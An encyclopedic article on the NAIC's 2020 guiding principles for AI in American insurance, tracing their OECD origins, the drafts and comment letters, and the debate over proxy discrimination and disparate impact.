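# The NAIC Principles on Artificial Intelligence of 2020

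## State insurance regulation, the OECD principles and the first draft, 2019 to early 2020

The NAIC Principles on Artificial Intelligence are a three-page set of guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in American insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work, adopted them on August 14, 2020. The regulators asked that AI in insurance be fair and ethical, accountable, compliant, transparent, and secure, safe and robust. The Principles have no legal force of their own and matter mostly because regulators later built on them, above all in the Model Bulletin of 2023, a template for a notice in which a state regulator tells insurers what it expects of their AI systems. The regulators adapted the Principles from a text that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an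 intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy democracies, had adopted in May 2019.

### Why the states regulate insurance, and what the NAIC can do

The states do most of the insurance regulation in the United States. This arrangement dates to *Paul v. Virginia* (1868), in which the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce and so lay outside federal regulation. The Court effectively reversed that decision in *U.S. v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). Congress responded a year later with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left insurance regulation to the states but kept the federal antitrust statutes and the Federal Trade Commission Act in force where state law does not regulate insurance.

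That condition gave state regulators a reason to show that they were regulating insurance effectively. According to the NAIC, they worked through the association after 1945 to strengthen state regulation and limit any future federal intervention. The model laws of that period set the pattern for today's rating laws, which govern how insurers may set prices.

The NAIC dates from 1871. According to its *Our Story*, the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the association and use it to coordinate the regulation of multistate insurers. It sets standards but cannot pass laws.

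The NAIC's most formal product is the model law, a draft statute for states to enact, and the requirements for one are strict. Under the framework described in ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Changes Model Law Policy* (2007), two committees must approve a project before drafting begins, and the subject must call for a uniform national standard. The finished text then needs a two-thirds vote in the responsible committee and another in the plenary of all commissioners. According to the NAIC (2023), commissioners who vote in favor also commit to devoting resources to the model in their own states. A model law has no legal force in a state until that state adopts it, which can take years and may never happen.

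Anything that does not meet these criteria becomes a guideline, a category that includes best practices, bulletins and guiding principles. States may choose whether to use a guideline. The AI Principles are guidelines, so an insurer's legal duties in 2020 came from each state's existing statutes.

In the fall of 2019 another NAIC group, the Big Data Working Group, concluded that existing law gave regulators adequate authority to review insurers' data and algorithms, including those obtained from outside vendors. The group was less sure about the vendors themselves, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. Its members discussed putting vendors under rules like those of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports, and requiring them to obtain licenses as advisory organizations, a type of company that state insurance law already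 covers.

### How insurers used AI, and what worried regulators

Insurers have always sorted customers by risk and charged them accordingly. Predictive models let them sort more finely and with more data, though the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group for home, auto and business insurers, cautioned in July 2020 that not every pricing model counts as AI. In the same letter, one of seven sets of comments in the NAIC's *Comments Artificial Intelligence (AI) Principles* (2020), the association also described using a model in claims handling to pick out the claims that look most like fraud, which human investigators then examine.

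Life insurers, by contrast, used the technology in underwriting, the process of deciding whether to cover an applicant and on what terms. Traditionally, this involved a medical examination. *NAIC Report* (Campbell, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the newer practice of accelerated underwriting, in which some applicants skip the examination if they meet certain thresholds, and the insurer assesses them with new data and algorithms instead. The companies, consultants and consumer advocates who briefed regulators agreed that traditional underwriting was still the norm but expected accelerated underwriting to spread over the next decade. The pandemic encouraged its use. The American Council of Life Insurers told the NAIC that stay-at-home orders kept insurers from collecting medical information directly from applicants, and that many turned to other sources.

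When the Big Data Working Group reviewed fraud detection, it raised the concern that some data points, such as where a consumer lives, might carry bias, according to *Innovation Whack-a-Mole*, a newsletter from the law firm Carlton Fields. If a model treats an address as a warning sign, honest people in that neighborhood will face more suspicion when they file a claim. Meanwhile, the NAIC's actuarial task force was drafting best practices for reviewing predictive models, including one that every input should have an intuitive or demonstrable relationship to expected losses.

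Richard Piazza, the chief actuary of Louisiana's insurance department, said that regulators increasingly had to evaluate complex models and needed guidance on how to do it. According to ThinkAdvisor's *State Insurance Regulators Post AI Principles Draft* (2019), consumer representatives and others argued that poorly designed systems or poor data could produce illegally arbitrary or discriminatory decisions, or decisions whose reasoning no human could review. In a statement in Business Record's *NAIC adopts guiding principles on use of AI in insurance industry*, Jon Godfread, the North Dakota commissioner who led the drafting of the Principles, named consumer privacy and "unintended discrimination that may be built into algorithms" as the new challenges.

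In insurance, "discrimination" can be lawful. An auto insurer may charge a driver with two recent at-fault crashes more than a driver with none, because the first driver will probably cost more to insure. The crash record is a *rating factor*, a characteristic of a customer or property that an insurer uses to set a price. If the insurer expects the same costs from two drivers but charges one of them more, that is *unfair discrimination*, which in insurance law means mainly a difference in price or coverage that expected costs do not justify. Many states also count as unfair any difference based on membership of a *protected class*, a group defined by a trait, such as race or religion, on which the law forbids discrimination. In those states an insurer may not set prices by religion even if its figures show a difference in cost.

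*Proxy discrimination* is discrimination through a seemingly neutral factor, such as a postal code, that stands in for a protected trait. The main dispute in the summer of 2020 was over whether it requires intent.

### The Working Group and its charge

The Innovation and Technology (EX) Task Force, the NAIC committee responsible for new technology, set up the Artificial Intelligence (EX) Working Group in the summer of 2019. Some accounts give the month as June, but August is better supported. Campbell and colleagues place the event at the NAIC's Summer National Meeting, held in New York in August. The NAIC's *Demystifying the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2019), a notice about an August 6 session that drew more than 325 people, reports the Task Force's motion as current news.

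The "EX" in both names refers to the Executive Committee, the top level of the NAIC. Members were to study the development of AI, its use in insurance, and its impact on consumer protection, privacy, the marketplace and the state-based regulatory framework. They were also to develop regulatory guidance, "beginning with guiding principles," by the 2020 Summer National Meeting, according to the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (EX) Working Group*. That gave them about a year, and the word "beginning" suggests that the NAIC expected to go further than principles.

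Godfread chaired the group, with Mark Afable of Wisconsin as vice chair. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (EX) Working Group* (2019) lists 24 states on the roll for the group's December meeting. By July 2020 Godfread also chaired the parent Task Force, so the same commissioner led both the drafting and the committee that received the draft.

On the working group's first call, on September 5, 2019, Godfread and Afable had Scott Kosnoff brief members on AI's benefits and risks and on the OECD principles, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's page *NAIC Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2019).

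### From the OECD's five principles to the NAIC's

On May 22, 2019, the OECD Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and universities had done the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The Recommendation contains five "values-based" principles for everyone involved with AI, followed by five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and the labor market.

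The insurance regulators seem to have started from the OECD principles for practical reasons. Forty-two countries, including the United States, had already signed up to them, and G20 leaders had welcomed a version in June 2019. An OECD recommendation is also nonbinding, like the guidance the Working Group had to write. The principles' aims suited insurance regulators reasonably well. JD Supra summarized them as promoting innovation while protecting privacy and transparency and preventing discrimination. The OECD had also addressed the principles to all "AI actors" according to their roles, which is convenient in an industry where one company builds a model, another supplies the data and a third sells the policy.

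The table sets the OECD principles beside the first public draft of the NAIC's, from December 2019.

| OECD principle, May 2019 | NAIC heading | Main changes in the December 2019 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None; traces under "Fair and ethical" | Beneficial outcomes stay; inequality and the environment go |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Fair and ethical | A list of insurance laws replaces human rights and democratic values |
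| Transparency and explainability | Transparent | Confidentiality for proprietary algorithms comes in |
| Robustness, security and safety | Secure, safe and robust | Very few |
| Accountability | Accountable | Responsibility extends to unintended impacts |
| None | Compliant | New |

The regulators kept a good deal almost word for word. The OECD defined AI actors as those who play an active role in the life cycle of an AI system, from design and data collection through model building and testing to deployment and monitoring. The NAIC's drafters took over the idea and narrowed it to insurers and others "facilitating the business of insurance." A data vendor that never meets a policyholder can therefore still be an AI actor. They also kept the OECD's two most concrete demands on security and safety. AI actors should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system, and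 they should manage its risks systematically at every phase. (In 2024 the OECD moved both demands to its accountability principle, so the NAIC's version matches the 2019 wording better than the current one.)

The largest omission from the NAIC draft was the OECD's principle of inclusive growth, which called for AI that advances the inclusion of underrepresented populations, reduces economic, social and gender inequalities, and protects natural environments. Most of this lies outside an insurance commissioner's job, so it is not surprising that the draft dropped it, along with labor rights and all five recommendations to governments. But the OECD had also listed equality and social justice among the values that AI actors should respect. The NAIC draft based fairness largely on obedience to existing law, including discrimination law, with a general duty to seek good outcomes and avoid harm.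 That left open whether insurers should do anything about unequal results that existing law does not clearly forbid. Regulators and industry argued about much the same question the following June.

The NAIC's drafters also made a smaller cut to the OECD's provision on explanations. The OECD wanted people adversely affected by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The NAIC draft kept the information about factors and a way to inquire or seek recourse, but dropped the information about logic. This omission is consistent with the protection the drafters added for proprietary algorithms, since an insurer that must explain a model's logic may have to reveal the model.

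The one wholly new principle was "Compliant." The OECD had treated the rule of law as one value among several, but the NAIC's members enforce dozens of different bodies of insurance law, and they gave compliance its own heading. Under this principle, an AI system must comply with the law of each jurisdiction, whether or not a violation is intentional, and AI actors must keep the system's data and be able to produce it as each jurisdiction requires. Companies already had to obey the law, and little of this was news to established insurers. It was probably more informative for the technology companies that were starting to sell data and models to insurers and had little experience of state insurance regulation.

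### The drafts up to May 2020

The Working Group collected comments on the OECD text before writing its own, and the letters were on the agenda when members met in Austin, Texas, on December 7, 2019. Members also had a draft from the North Dakota Insurance Department, Godfread's agency. ThinkAdvisor reported that they agreed that day to seek comments on a text based on this draft, with a deadline of January 17, 2020.

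The December draft already had the five headings of the final Principles. In several places it used "must" for the duties of AI actors, even though no one had to follow the document. The drafters later softened much of this language.

The Working Group was on its third draft when it met by conference call on May 5, 2020. According to a later note on JD Supra, most of the discussion concerned wording, but members also settled some matters of substance. They intended the principles to apply to third parties such as rating and advisory organizations as well as to insurers, and they expected an insurer to be responsible for any AI that its service providers used. They thought regulators should have access to much more information about how a system works than consumers would want or find useful, but that consumers had a right to know what information an insurer used and where it came from.

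The members did not address how such disclosures would fit with those privacy law already required, although another NAIC group was discussing revisions to the model privacy laws that same day. Soon after the call, the Working Group published a fourth draft without setting a deadline for comments or a date for its next call. The Summer National Meeting was less than three months away.

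## The text adopted in August 2020 and how it changed in drafting

The Working Group approved its text on June 30, 2020, with fifteen states in favor and one abstaining, according to Faegre Drinker's *NAIC's Artificial Intelligence Working Group Adopts Principles for AI* (2020). The parent Task Force took up the text on July 23, and Hilton's *State Insurance Regulators Tangle Again On ‘Proxy Discrimination’* (2020) reported little agreement among its members on the wording about proxy discrimination. The Task Force adopted the Principles unanimously on August 7, according to a report on the summer meeting published by JD Supra. The Executive Committee adopted them on August 13 and the full membership on August 14, also unanimously, according to Simpson Thacher's *NAIC Adopts Guiding Principles On Insurers’ Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In June, the life insurers' trade group, ACLI,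 had expected the final vote to come later, at the fall meeting.

Between December and June, the drafters mostly replaced broad social tests with legal ones. Between June and August, they removed two sentences that would have protected insurers and added a duty to remedy harm. Most of these later changes match requests in the July comment letters from the Connecticut Insurance Department and the Center for Economic Justice (CEJ), a consumer advocacy group.

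| Subject | December 2019 draft | June text | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties named | None | Rating and advisory organizations | Data providers as well |
| Benefits and costs | Benefits should exceed cultural, social and legal costs | No such test | No such test |
| Bad outcomes | Minimize them | Avoid harmful or unintended consequences | Avoid them, and correct and remediate any that occur |
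| Monitoring | Human | Human or otherwise | Human or otherwise |
| Remedy for a violation | No limit | Correction only, unless someone was negligent | No limit |
| Decision that would have been the same without AI | Not mentioned | Not a violation | Not mentioned |
| Secrecy of algorithms | Allowed, alongside adherence to state rules | Allowed, alongside adherence to state rules | Allowed if the AI actor can demonstrate adherence to state law |

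### The preamble

In the December draft, the NAIC recommended that AI actors "adhere to" the principles. The adopted text recommends that they "promote, consider, monitor, and uphold" them according to their respective roles. The new wording is looser, since a company can consider a principle and then decide against it, though "uphold" still implies some commitment. The timing of the change is unclear because the July letters quote both versions of the opening.

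Connecticut and CEJ each asked for two additions to the preamble and got them. The first named data providers among the AI actors. CEJ pointed out that many of the new companies selling algorithms to insurers were not licensed as rating or advisory organizations, so the June wording might have seemed not to cover them. The second added "fair" to the qualities that regulators expect of an AI system's outputs. The June list had left it out, even though "fair and ethical" was the first principle.

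The rest of the preamble concerns how regulators should use the document, which is meant to help them and the NAIC's committees deal with particular uses of AI in insurance. Oversight may vary with the risk to the consumer, and regulators should apply the principles in a way that promotes innovation while protecting consumers.

Suppose, for example, that an auto insurer selling in six states buys a pricing model from a software vendor. The model calculates each customer's premium using telematics, the data that a phone or a device in the car records about how someone drives. Both companies are AI actors. The vendor is accountable for its part in building the model, and the insurer for deciding to use it.

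### Fair and ethical

The first half of this principle is about obeying the law at every stage of a system's life. It lists the main areas of insurance law, including unfair discrimination, underwriting, rates, claims and solvency. The drafters added privacy and consumer protection to the list after December. The trade group America's Health Insurance Plans wanted to change "unfair discrimination" to "unlawful discrimination" because people disagree about what is fair. The NAIC kept "unfair," which already has a legal meaning in insurance.

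The second half goes further than existing law. It says AI actors should pursue beneficial outcomes for consumers, consistent with the "risk-based foundation of insurance," and avoid proxy discrimination against protected classes. They should not design systems to harm or deceive people.

The December draft said that benefits to "consumers and society" should be greater than the "cultural, social, and legal costs." It is hard to see how an insurer would have calculated that, but the test would have given regulators a reason to ask whether an insurer should use a system at all. The telematics model, for example, might lower premiums for most drivers while recording everywhere they go. The December wording would have required the insurer to weigh the savings against the loss of privacy, whereas the adopted wording requires it to comply with privacy law and seek good outcomes for its customers.

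The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) wanted to cut "beneficial outcomes" as well. It argued that customers would not agree on what counts as a benefit. A model that detects fraud, for example, lowers premiums for honest customers, but the person it catches is unlikely to consider that beneficial. APCIA also questioned how a well-designed system could be implemented differently from its design, and suggested dropping the sentence on harm. The objection to "beneficial" is a fair criticism of the wording. The objection about design is weak, because a model fitted to data can treat a group of customers in a way that nobody designed. The NAIC kept both passages.

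Connecticut and CEJ wanted to add that AI actors should correct harmful or unintended consequences and compensate for them. The adopted text uses "remediates" instead, which can include a refund but doesn't require one. If the telematics model overcharged some drivers, "compensates" would have meant paying them, whereas under "remediates" an insurer could argue that it had fixed the problem by repricing their policies from the next renewal.

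### Accountable

Under this principle, AI actors are responsible for the impacts of their systems, including unintended ones. They should keep the data behind a system's final outcome and be able to produce it as each state's law requires. In the hypothetical case, a regulator might ask two years later why one driver paid $1,400. The insurer would need that driver's trip data and a record of which model version was running at the time. If the vendor holds both, the contract should give the insurer access to them.

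AI actors should also have safeguards in proportion to the risks, including monitoring. The December draft called for "ongoing human monitoring." This became "ongoing (human or otherwise) monitoring," with human intervention "when appropriate." The change is practical, because no one can read thousands of quotes a day, and software can flag a sudden jump in prices for one type of car. But an insurer could now follow the principle without anyone looking at the model's output until the software flags a problem.

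In the June text, this principle ended by stating that if an AI system's impact violated existing regulation and no one had been negligent in creating, implementing or monitoring the system, the remedy should be "correction of said impact." CEJ objected in a letter to the NAIC, using the example of a flawed algorithm that systematically overcharges customers by 10%. Under current law, CEJ wrote, the insurer would have to fix the algorithm and refund the money. Under the June text, the insurer would owe customers nothing unless someone could show negligence.

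In the invented case, suppose that 2,000 drivers each paid $1,100 instead of $1,000, and that the insurer and the vendor had both tested the model with reasonable care. On CEJ's reading, the insurer would fix the model and keep the extra $200,000. But the "impact" of an overcharge is that customers lose money, so correcting it could well mean paying them back. The sentence did not make clear whether customers would be repaid, which mattered most to them, and the insurer would have had a financial reason to prefer the narrow reading.

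APCIA wanted to go further in the other direction, arguing that corrective action is the proper remedy for ordinary negligence too. It proposed limiting the remedy to corrective action in the absence of "willful and wanton" negligence. That much higher threshold generally requires something like a conscious disregard of a known danger. If the vendor had carelessly skipped a routine test, the insurer's customers would still have been entitled only to a correction.

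Connecticut's commissioner, Andrew Mais, wrote that guidance for AI actors should not limit the repercussions of a violation, and that the sentence might hamper regulators' future enforcement. The NAIC deleted the sentence.

### Compliant

The adopted text kept the December draft's duty to obey each jurisdiction's insurance law. It added that AI actors must have the "knowledge and resources" to do so, while the December draft called only for specific knowledge of the law. The insurer in the example therefore needs people who can check the vendor's model against the rules of six states. If one of those states forbids a rating factor that the other five allow, the insurer needs a version of the model without it.

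The drafters used "must" throughout this principle but changed it to "should" in much of the rest of the text. This makes sense, as companies already have these duties. The drafters also removed a reference to "agreed upon cultural, social, and legal standards," and the adopted text mentions only legal standards, including those on privacy and data security.

The second deleted sentence, at the end of this principle, provided that a decision made with an AI system "shall not be held in violation of existing regulation" if the decision would have been the same without AI. It was presumably meant to ensure that insurers were not worse off for using new technology, but its literal wording also protected unlawful decisions. If an underwriter had been turning applicants away for an unlawful reason and the insurer then automated the practice, the AI system's refusals would not have been a violation,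 because they would have been the same as before. Connecticut similarly said that the sentence seemed to protect AI-based decisions more than conventional ones.

CEJ also thought the test was impossible to apply. Insurers often use AI to replace an old method with an entirely new one, so there is no "same decision" to compare. For example, a driver's telematics premium depends on braking and mileage data that the insurer did not have before. No one can say what the insurer would have charged from that data without a model to process it.

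CEJ objected more broadly that both sentences referred to violations of *existing* regulation, while one purpose of the Principles was to tell insurers what regulators expected where no regulation existed yet. Neither sentence appeared in the text adopted in August.

### Transparent

AI actors should tell stakeholders, without being asked, what kind of data a system uses, for what purpose, and with what consequences. The Working Group had discussed this list on its May call (JD Supra, 2020). The auto insurer might tell customers that it records hard braking and mileage, that it uses them to set premiums, and that frequent hard braking can raise the price. A customer whose premium goes up should then be able to ask why and get an easily understood explanation of the factors. A regulator could receive a more technical answer to the same question.

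The December draft said that AI actors "must be transparent about the use of AI." By June this had become "should commit to transparency." The only "must" left under this heading is in the statement that AI actors "must have the ability to protect confidentiality of proprietary algorithms."

Commenters disagreed about that clause. The Consumer Data Industry Association represents credit bureaus and other consumer reporting agencies. Its members supply insurers with credit-based insurance scores, which use a person's credit history to predict claims. The association accepted that nothing should be confidential from regulators, but worried that competitors could use public records requests to obtain scoring models that companies had filed with the state. It warned that weak confidentiality protection would hurt small and medium-sized insurers most, because they rely on outside suppliers.

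CEJ considered the clause overbroad, though it did not oppose protecting trade secrets. State public records laws already balance a company's interest in secrecy against the public's right to know, and CEJ feared that the clause would override them. Nonbinding guidance cannot override a statute, so the danger was smaller than CEJ suggested, but a company might still have cited the clause to resist disclosure. The NAIC adopted a condition proposed by Connecticut. AI actors may keep their algorithms confidential provided they can demonstrate that they follow the law of each state where they use AI. In the invented case, the vendor can keep its formula from competitors, but it or the insurer must be able to show regulators that the formula is lawful. Whether a member of the public can obtain the filing still depends on the state.

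The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), which represents insurers owned by their policyholders, objected to a different phrase, which said that consumers and regulators should have a way to "inquire about, review and seek recourse for" decisions driven by AI. NAMIC asked the Task Force to remove the part about recourse, arguing that it could encourage unwarranted litigation. The phrase stayed in, but it applies only "consistent with applicable laws and regulations," and the text sets up no appeals process. A driver who thinks the telematics premium is wrong can complain to the insurer or the state insurance department, as before. The NAIC's one-line summary of this principle, quoted in Hennosy (2020), does not mention recourse.

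### Secure, safe and robust

The December draft called for AI systems to function "accurately and appropriately" in normal and adverse conditions, while the adopted text calls for them to function in compliance with applicable laws and regulations. For a pricing model the two standards overlap, because state rating laws forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and a badly inaccurate model will probably produce such rates. But if the telematics model slightly misjudges drivers in snowy areas without making the rates unlawful, it would have fallen short of the December standard and can still meet the adopted one. The standards differ more for uses such as customer service, where a chatbot can be unhelpful without breaking any law.

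The drafters also relaxed the demand for traceability to a "reasonable level" and replaced "state-of-the-art" methods of analysis with industry best practices. The insurer should still be able to reconstruct which data and which version of the model produced a given price. It should also continuously manage risks to privacy, digital security and fair treatment. In this case, that would include protecting the location data from theft and rechecking the model whenever the vendor updates it.

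### Guidance without liability

According to the preamble, the Principles are guidance that does not "carry the weight of law or impose any legal liability." A commissioner can act under the state's rating statute if the auto insurer charges unlawful rates, but the Principles give the commissioner no power to penalize it for merely failing to pursue beneficial outcomes for consumers. America's Health Insurance Plans welcomed the nonbinding status as a "foundational decision," given how fast the technology was changing.

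APCIA still had concerns and asked for a statement that the Principles were not intended to expand current law. It also asked for a statement that they did not encourage liability for individual employees, because the term "AI actor" is broad and compliance is required even where a violation is unintentional. The NAIC added neither statement, though the preamble's disclaimer arguably covers both points.

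Hennosy, an insurance writer and former public affairs manager of the NAIC, thought the Principles were close to worthless, not even a "pretense of regulation." Few insurance statutes mention AI, so an instruction to respect the rule of law settles little. A regulator who applied old statutes to AI would face litigation with no clear text to rely on, and one who preferred to do nothing could say that the insurance code never defines AI. Hennosy compared the "responsible disclosures" to the notices of changed terms that come with software updates.

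Some of Hennosy's criticism goes too far. Hennosy relied on the NAIC's short summaries of the principles and complained that they addressed "businesses, professionals, and stakeholders" when state regulators have authority only over the business of insurance. The full text is addressed to those "facilitating the business of insurance." A rating law also doesn't have to mention AI to apply to it. An unfairly discriminatory rate is unlawful whether an actuary or a neural network produced it, and another NAIC group had concluded in 2019 that regulators already had adequate authority to review insurers' algorithms. But Hennosy was right that the text contains no test that an insurer could clearly fail without also breaking some other law. The drafters also did not define AI, so the credit bureaus' association worried that the transparency principle might cover ordinary predictive models as well.

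NAMIC saw a danger in the same vagueness. Its letter warned that others look to NAIC publications, "aspirational or otherwise," in litigation and administrative reviews, and might use the Principles in ways the NAIC had not intended. A plaintiff's lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful insurer does, and an examiner could use them as a list of questions. Both could do this even if the document was not binding, and undefined terms would give them more room to interpret it. Connecticut had the opposite concern when it opposed the two deleted sentences, which it worried insurers could quote against regulators in an enforcement case.

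NAMIC's expectation seems more realistic than Hennosy's. ACLI, which supported the Principles, said on the day of the June vote that they "will inform the work of other NAIC initiatives and state actions." Faegre Drinker likewise told clients in *NAIC Adopts Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the document had no legal effect but would be the basis for future regulatory work. Binding duties did follow in some states. NAMIC worried most about the term "proxy discrimination," which it wanted the NAIC to leave out or at least pair with a strong statement supporting risk-based pricing.

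## The dispute over proxy discrimination, from June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020, when the Working Group was close to finishing its text. On June 18 the Center for Economic Justice (CEJ), a consumer group, sent a paper to five NAIC groups in which it quoted insurance executives' recent statements against racism and asked regulators to act on them. CEJ wanted a "core AI insurance principle" recognizing disparate impact as unfair discrimination (Center for Economic Justice, 2020). *Disparate impact* is a disproportionate effect of a neutral practice on a protected class. Where the law recognizes the concept, a practice can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate.

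One of CEJ's examples was an insurance score that TransUnion, a credit bureau, built from court records, including charges that courts later dismissed. The US Department of Justice had found that African Americans were 67% of the population of Ferguson, Missouri, but 93% of the people arrested there, and that differences in lawbreaking could not explain the gap. An insurer using such a score could charge Black customers more without knowing anyone's race.

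The phrase "proxy discrimination" entered the June text, and Campbell and colleagues credit CEJ with suggesting it. In its June paper, CEJ treated proxy discrimination and disparate impact as the same thing. Most insurers did not accept this, and much of the later argument was about it. Faegre Drinker reported that before the vote on June 30, Godfread said regulators were committed to addressing discriminatory practices while preserving appropriate underwriting.

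In late July the NAIC announced a Special Committee on Race and Insurance, which 50 of its 56 member jurisdictions had joined by the summer meeting. The committee was to identify practices that might disadvantage minorities and recommend what to do about them. Its co-chair, NAIC President Raymond Farmer, described the principle on proxy discrimination as part of the association's wider work on racial equity. At a special session in August, a consumer advocate reported that vendors were giving insurers data on people's shopping habits, voting history and social media contacts, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Report 2020 Summer National Meeting* (2020).

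### What the commenters wanted in July

America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP) took proxy discrimination to mean disparate impact from variables that correlate with a protected class. In a letter to the NAIC, it argued that insurers could not practically remove every variable with a slight correlation, and asked the NAIC to add "unlawful" before "proxy discrimination". This would have made the phrase largely redundant, since the Principles already called for AI actors to obey the law.

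On June 30 ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, supported the reference to proxy discrimination but called the concept "rather new." It said life insurers understood the phrase to mean that AI should not make underwriting decisions that unfair trade practices laws already prohibit. In its July letter, ACLI asked for a conversation about what the term meant.

The property insurers' groups were less comfortable with the term "proxy discrimination." APCIA had "reservations" because it was undefined, although APCIA's own redraft kept the term and added that AI actors should adhere to "sound insurance principles grounded in effective solvency regulation." NAMIC wanted the term either dropped or paired with support for risk-based pricing. It feared that regulators would use the term to eliminate neutral rating factors that predict losses, or would encourage insurers to collect data on race. NAMIC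 argued that insurers mostly do not know their customers' race, and that pricing purely on risk is therefore an "antidote" to racial discrimination, but a model without data on race can still distinguish customers by race if other data carry the same information.

CEJ replied that the phrase was "crystal clear" and that a guiding principle did not need the detailed definitions of a statute. It also wrote that the phrase should stay for a practical reason, because insurers and vendors presenting their models at NAIC meetings always answered "nothing" when asked what they had done to look for racial bias. CEJ questioned whom the trade groups were speaking for, since the insurer Nationwide had just asked the federal housing department to pause a proposal that civil rights advocates said would gut the department's disparate impact rule.

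CEJ was right that a principle can be useful without a statutory definition, but the term "proxy discrimination" was not completely clear. AHIP, ACLI and CEJ had already given it different meanings, and CEJ later changed its own.

### Hypertension and the "risk-based foundation"

When the Task Force met on July 23, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, supported substitute wording from North Dakota. Ommen gave the example of hypertension, which is linked to race but also to smoking. Ommen said that life insurance premiums probably correlate with race too, but that they do not cause the underlying inequities, which society should address where they arise. CEJ's director, Birny Birnbaum, called this "simply and factually incorrect." According to Hilton, Birnbaum said that insurers could still use a variable to the extent that it predicted an outcome, but not to the extent that it correlated with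 a protected class.

The two were probably closer on hypertension than they sounded. High blood pressure predicts earlier death whatever a person's race, so insurers could use it under Birnbaum's rule. Birnbaum said much the same in March 2021 to the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers. The minutes, *Special Committee on Race in Insurance Underwriting Interim Committee Meeting* (2021), record Birnbaum's view that effects of past discrimination such as shorter life expectancy "can't be separated from actuarial analysis." The two disagreed mainly over whether insurers should have to check how much of a variable's predictive power comes from race.

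The NAIC kept the phrase but began the sentence with "Consistent with the risk-based foundation of insurance." Hilton described North Dakota's wording without quoting it, so it is unclear whether the new clause came from there. The clause does roughly what Ommen wanted and is close to NAMIC's second choice. Insurers can read it as permission to use any factor that predicts losses, while CEJ can read it as a reason to test factors, because one that works only as a stand-in for race does not measure risk. This ambiguity probably helped the NAIC adopt the text unanimously.

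### Disparate impact in law

How state insurance law treats discrimination helps explain the insurers' alarm. Shapo, a lawyer and former director of the Illinois insurance department, described a two-step rule in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020). Prices must follow expected costs, except where a legislature has forbidden a particular factor, such as race, on social grounds. "There is no third step," Shapo wrote. On this view, a neutral factor's unequal effect on a protected class does not make it unfair. Shapo also quoted an earlier brief in which the NAIC told the Supreme Court that the disparate impact approach "overthrows state laws" allowing insurers to use rational, neutral guidelines.

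Federal housing law, by contrast, allows disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court upheld them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and CEJ says the Act also covers home insurance. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, set out the usual test in slides for the NAIC's *Special (EX) Committee on Race and Insurance Workstream Three* (2021). A challenger has to show that a practice has a discriminatory effect on a protected class. The practice can still be lawful if it has a necessary relationship to a legitimate interest and no less discriminatory alternative is available.

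An unequal result is therefore only the start of the inquiry. Erin Collins of NAMIC missed this when telling NCOIL that a typical disparate impact analysis would probably rule out the age of a car as a rating factor if some group drove a disproportionate number of two-year-old cars. An insurer should be able to defend using a car's age if it predicts claims and no alternative that discriminates less predicts them as well. Collins's point about data was stronger, because insurers would need to know customers' protected traits to run the test. CEJ suggested estimating race from surnames and census data, which avoids asking customers but will misclassify some of them.

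### The competing definitions

NCOIL wrote a definition first. In July 2020 it had urged the NAIC not to intrude on the role of state legislators, and in March 2021 its committee on race voted 7–3 to define proxy discrimination in a model act. NCOIL (2021) defined it as "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for race, color, creed, national origin or sexual orientation, to deny someone coverage or a better rate because of that trait. Under the model act, a rate set this way is unfair even if expected costs justify it.

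The sponsors argued that the word "proxy" implies a deliberate act. This is not very convincing, because one dictionary definition they cited was something used to represent another thing "that you are trying to measure," which requires no wish to discriminate. Their stronger reason was to keep proxy discrimination separate from disparate impact, which they wanted legislatures to consider one rating factor at a time. Edmond Jordan, a Louisiana representative who voted no, doubted that the definition would reduce discrimination at all. The definition also applies to "regulatory guidance documents" that state officials use, so in a state that enacted it, "proxy discrimination" in the NAIC's Principles would arguably take on NCOIL's meaning.

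APCIA supported NCOIL's wording. It regards proxy discrimination as a type of *disparate treatment* (intentional discrimination) in which someone uses a technically neutral category to evade a ban. It wanted regulators to keep the courts' definitions so that insurers would not face different standards in state and federal court for the same practice.

CEJ rejected the requirement of intent. In June 2020 it had treated proxy discrimination and disparate impact as the same thing, but by December 2021 it distinguished them. It defined proxy discrimination as the use of a permitted factor that causes "unnecessary, disproportionate outcomes" at least partly because the factor correlates with a protected trait. It defined disparate impact as the disproportionate outcomes that insurers could not reduce without compromising risk-based pricing.

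CEJ bases its definition on the idea of a spurious correlation. In the early 1990s, a Texas insurer wanted to give a discount to homeowners who had stayed with it for several years. In CEJ's illustrative figures, claims fell from 64% of premiums for first-year customers to 60% for those in their eighth year. But the insurer had mixed homeowners with renters, who had higher claims relative to premiums and rarely stayed long. Once it separated the two groups, tenure made no difference. CEJ argues that a factor can stand in for race in the same way, and that removing it makes prices more accurate.

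Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was worried about a different case, in which the forbidden trait actually predicts losses. Victims of domestic violence, for example, are at higher risk of insured property losses. A model barred from using that history could find traces of it in social media data and charge victims more, without anyone intending or noticing it. A test for accuracy would not catch the problem, because the proxy makes the prices more accurate. Schwarcz proposed that using a neutral trait should count as proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected class and the trait's predictive power comes from standing in for membership in that class.

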